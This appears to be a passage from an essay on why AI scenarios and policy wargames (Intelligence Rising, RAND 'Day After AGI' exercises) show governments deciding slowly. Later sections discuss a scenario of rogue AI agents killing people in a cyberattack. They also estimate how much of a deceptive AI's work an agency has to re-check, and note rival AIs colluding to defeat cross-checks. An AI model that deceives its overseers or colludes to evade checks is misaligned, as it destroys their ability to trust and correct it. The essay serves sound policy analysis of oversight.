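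Later research found the same error outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that people who underestimated compound interest more tended to borrow more and save less. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans early in the COVID pandemic thought the virus was spreading linearly, and that correcting this increased their support for social distancing. This result is more hopeful than the 1975 one, perhaps because people only had to take the growth seriously, not calculate it.

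Experts make similar mistakes about AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports that experts and professional forecasters at a 2022 tournament predicted AI test scores and computing power for 2024 and 2025, and their forecasts were all too low. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors had designed Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to advanced AI. To unsettle the players, they made its technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate, and the designers admit that they still find its implications hard to accept.

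This bias doesn't explain why scenarios have fast laboratories, because Kokotajlo and others calculate research speed. It is more likely to affect the parts of a story that nobody calculates, such as how the White House works, which an author may judge by feel. The research also gives a reason for officials in a story to act late, since they would probably dismiss the first few doublings as unimportant. An AI adviser could draw the curve for them, and looking at it might help, as it did with the virus.

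### Presidents and committees that readers recognise

A story needs people whose choices a reader can follow, such as a president who reads a memo, argues with his advisers and signs an order. An agency where thousands of AI systems settle a rule overnight is much harder to write about. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers who extrapolated technology seriously found they could no longer see past a certain point. Keeping today's offices in place is one way around that difficulty.

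It is hard to prove that any particular scenario writer chose fast technological progress for convenience, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues come close to admitting it. In a footnote, they say that a practical reason for speeding up the technology in their game, Intelligence Rising, was that geopolitics would stay relatively familiar throughout. The players liked familiarity too, and many resisted the idea that one company could grow rich enough to control the future, although the East India Company once ruled large parts of India.

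Real institutions sometimes change their schedules faster than these scenarios suggest. Sarma and colleagues recount that the *International AI Safety Report* was meant to appear once a year, but after the first edition in January 2025 its writers issued two updates that autumn because AI capabilities had advanced. Sarma and colleagues also warn planners against being drawn to "comfortable, seemingly probable futures".

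### Games in which the designers set the clock

Intelligence Rising has four teams: the American government, the Chinese government and a large technology company from each country. The facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research capacity, and all the teams' choices take effect at the same time. The American government faces an election every two turns, or four years, so each turn represents two years. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an earlier version with four to eight turns of one or two years each.

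Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments in the game are "reactive and slow", but this result comes partly from their design of the game, in which companies race ahead unless governments act early.

The rules also mean that governments and companies decide at the same tempo, two policy actions every two years. The governments fall behind because technology advances each turn and their players spend their actions on other matters. In some games, government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale. This is evidence that people misjudge what matters rather than that they take too long to decide.

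No player represents a legislature. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may add a check to represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit by the company, and dice help to decide such contests. The eight roles in a version that Avin and colleagues tested were two presidents, two defence chiefs, two chief executives and two heads of AI laboratories. In early games, the designers found that adding actors without advanced AI, or direct authority over it, changed little. That is a fair reason to leave out a charity but a weaker one to leave out Congress, which could create such authority.

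RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises run on a much shorter timescale. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. For two hours, 10 to 16 players, many of them current or former officials, act as the senior committee that advises the President on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible.

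The committee decides once a week because the designers wrote the scenario that way. The story takes place 12 to 18 months ahead, and unless the designers specify otherwise, the players must assume that the world works as it does now. This is sensible for training officials, who would have to handle a crisis next year with the staff and laws in place then. But the exercise can't show whether those officials would decide faster with advanced AI, because the instructions leave institutions as they are.

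Other RAND games use the same "Day After" approach. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game about an AI-designed virus, run ten times with 119 participants. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, so many officials may have formed their sense of an AI crisis in a meeting where someone else set the pace.

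Games are still useful evidence about what people want under pressure. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than experts who only thought about it. In the RAND game, the players couldn't agree on a response until they knew who was behind the attack. An attack by China might require military preparations around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would require China's help in shutting down networks. The players thought the US could hardly do both. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, lists the ability to act on compressed timescales among the needs players identified in the Two Moonshots game.

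AI could speed up the search for the attacker, but much of the evidence would be on private networks, and the government would need their owners to hand it over. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. An agency can plan those steps years ahead and take them before it finishes the investigation.

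### Causes that survive better AI

The need for consent is the clearest of these causes, and the AI Kill Switch Act's months in committee are an example. How long consent takes depends on how many people have to agree and how frightened they are, so an author who relies on this cause should say who is refusing and what they want.

Verification between rivals also takes time, and Intelligence Rising offers better evidence on this point than on slow governments. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one cheated. The question may have prompted them to consider cheating, and players near the end of a game have no future reputation to protect. Still, cheating was the players' own choice and not a result of the length of a turn.

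Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that deals made in a hurry near the end usually failed, and that the best outcomes came from years of building trust. AI can draft a treaty overnight, but a country still needs years to build a record of keeping its word. Inspected chips, as in *Plan A* and the slowdown ending, reduce the trust a treaty needs, but they take time to make and install.

Distrust of AI that may deceive its users is harder to measure, because its effect depends on how much people check. Take the invented agency with the 60-day review again. Suppose an AI does the whole review in minutes, the staff spend one day reading the result, and they redo a share *c* of the work by hand. The review then takes

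1 + 60*c* days.

They finish in seven days if they redo a tenth of it, but they need 31 if they redo half, in which case the AI has only halved the delay.

How much of an AI's work an agency should redo depends on whether it fears mistakes or deception. If the AI makes honest mistakes on one page in twenty, checking 60 random pages will find at least one about 95% of the time, however long the file is. If the AI is deceptive and needs only one false page to mislead the agency, redoing a tenth of the file gives a 10% chance of catching it. A rival company's AI could check the rest, but not if the two AIs cooperate, as the American and Chinese systems do in both endings of *AI 2027*. An agency that suspects deception therefore has a good reason to keep deciding slowly, even if its AI is very capable.

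### Authors who want people to decide

Some authors may keep people in charge because they think people ought to be. Narayanan and Kapoor say directly that societies shouldn't hand over large experiments on the public to AI. Kulveit and colleagues support laws that require human approval for important decisions, although they expect companies to find ways around those laws.

This reason passes the test, since it would still hold with better AI. But it explains who decides, not how long the decision takes. A president who insists on signing every order himself could still sign within the hour if he trusted the briefing. If he takes a month, the author needs to give another cause for the delay, such as the need to consult people or check the evidence.

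Assuming a limit can also turn a hope into a prediction without the reader noticing. An author who thinks people should keep control may write a story in which they do, even though the competition in the story would push them to give it up. One check is whether keeping control puts anyone in the story at a disadvantage. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about three rival companies, it slows Elara-3's makers, whose AI has to wait for human permission while Agent-4 acts at once.
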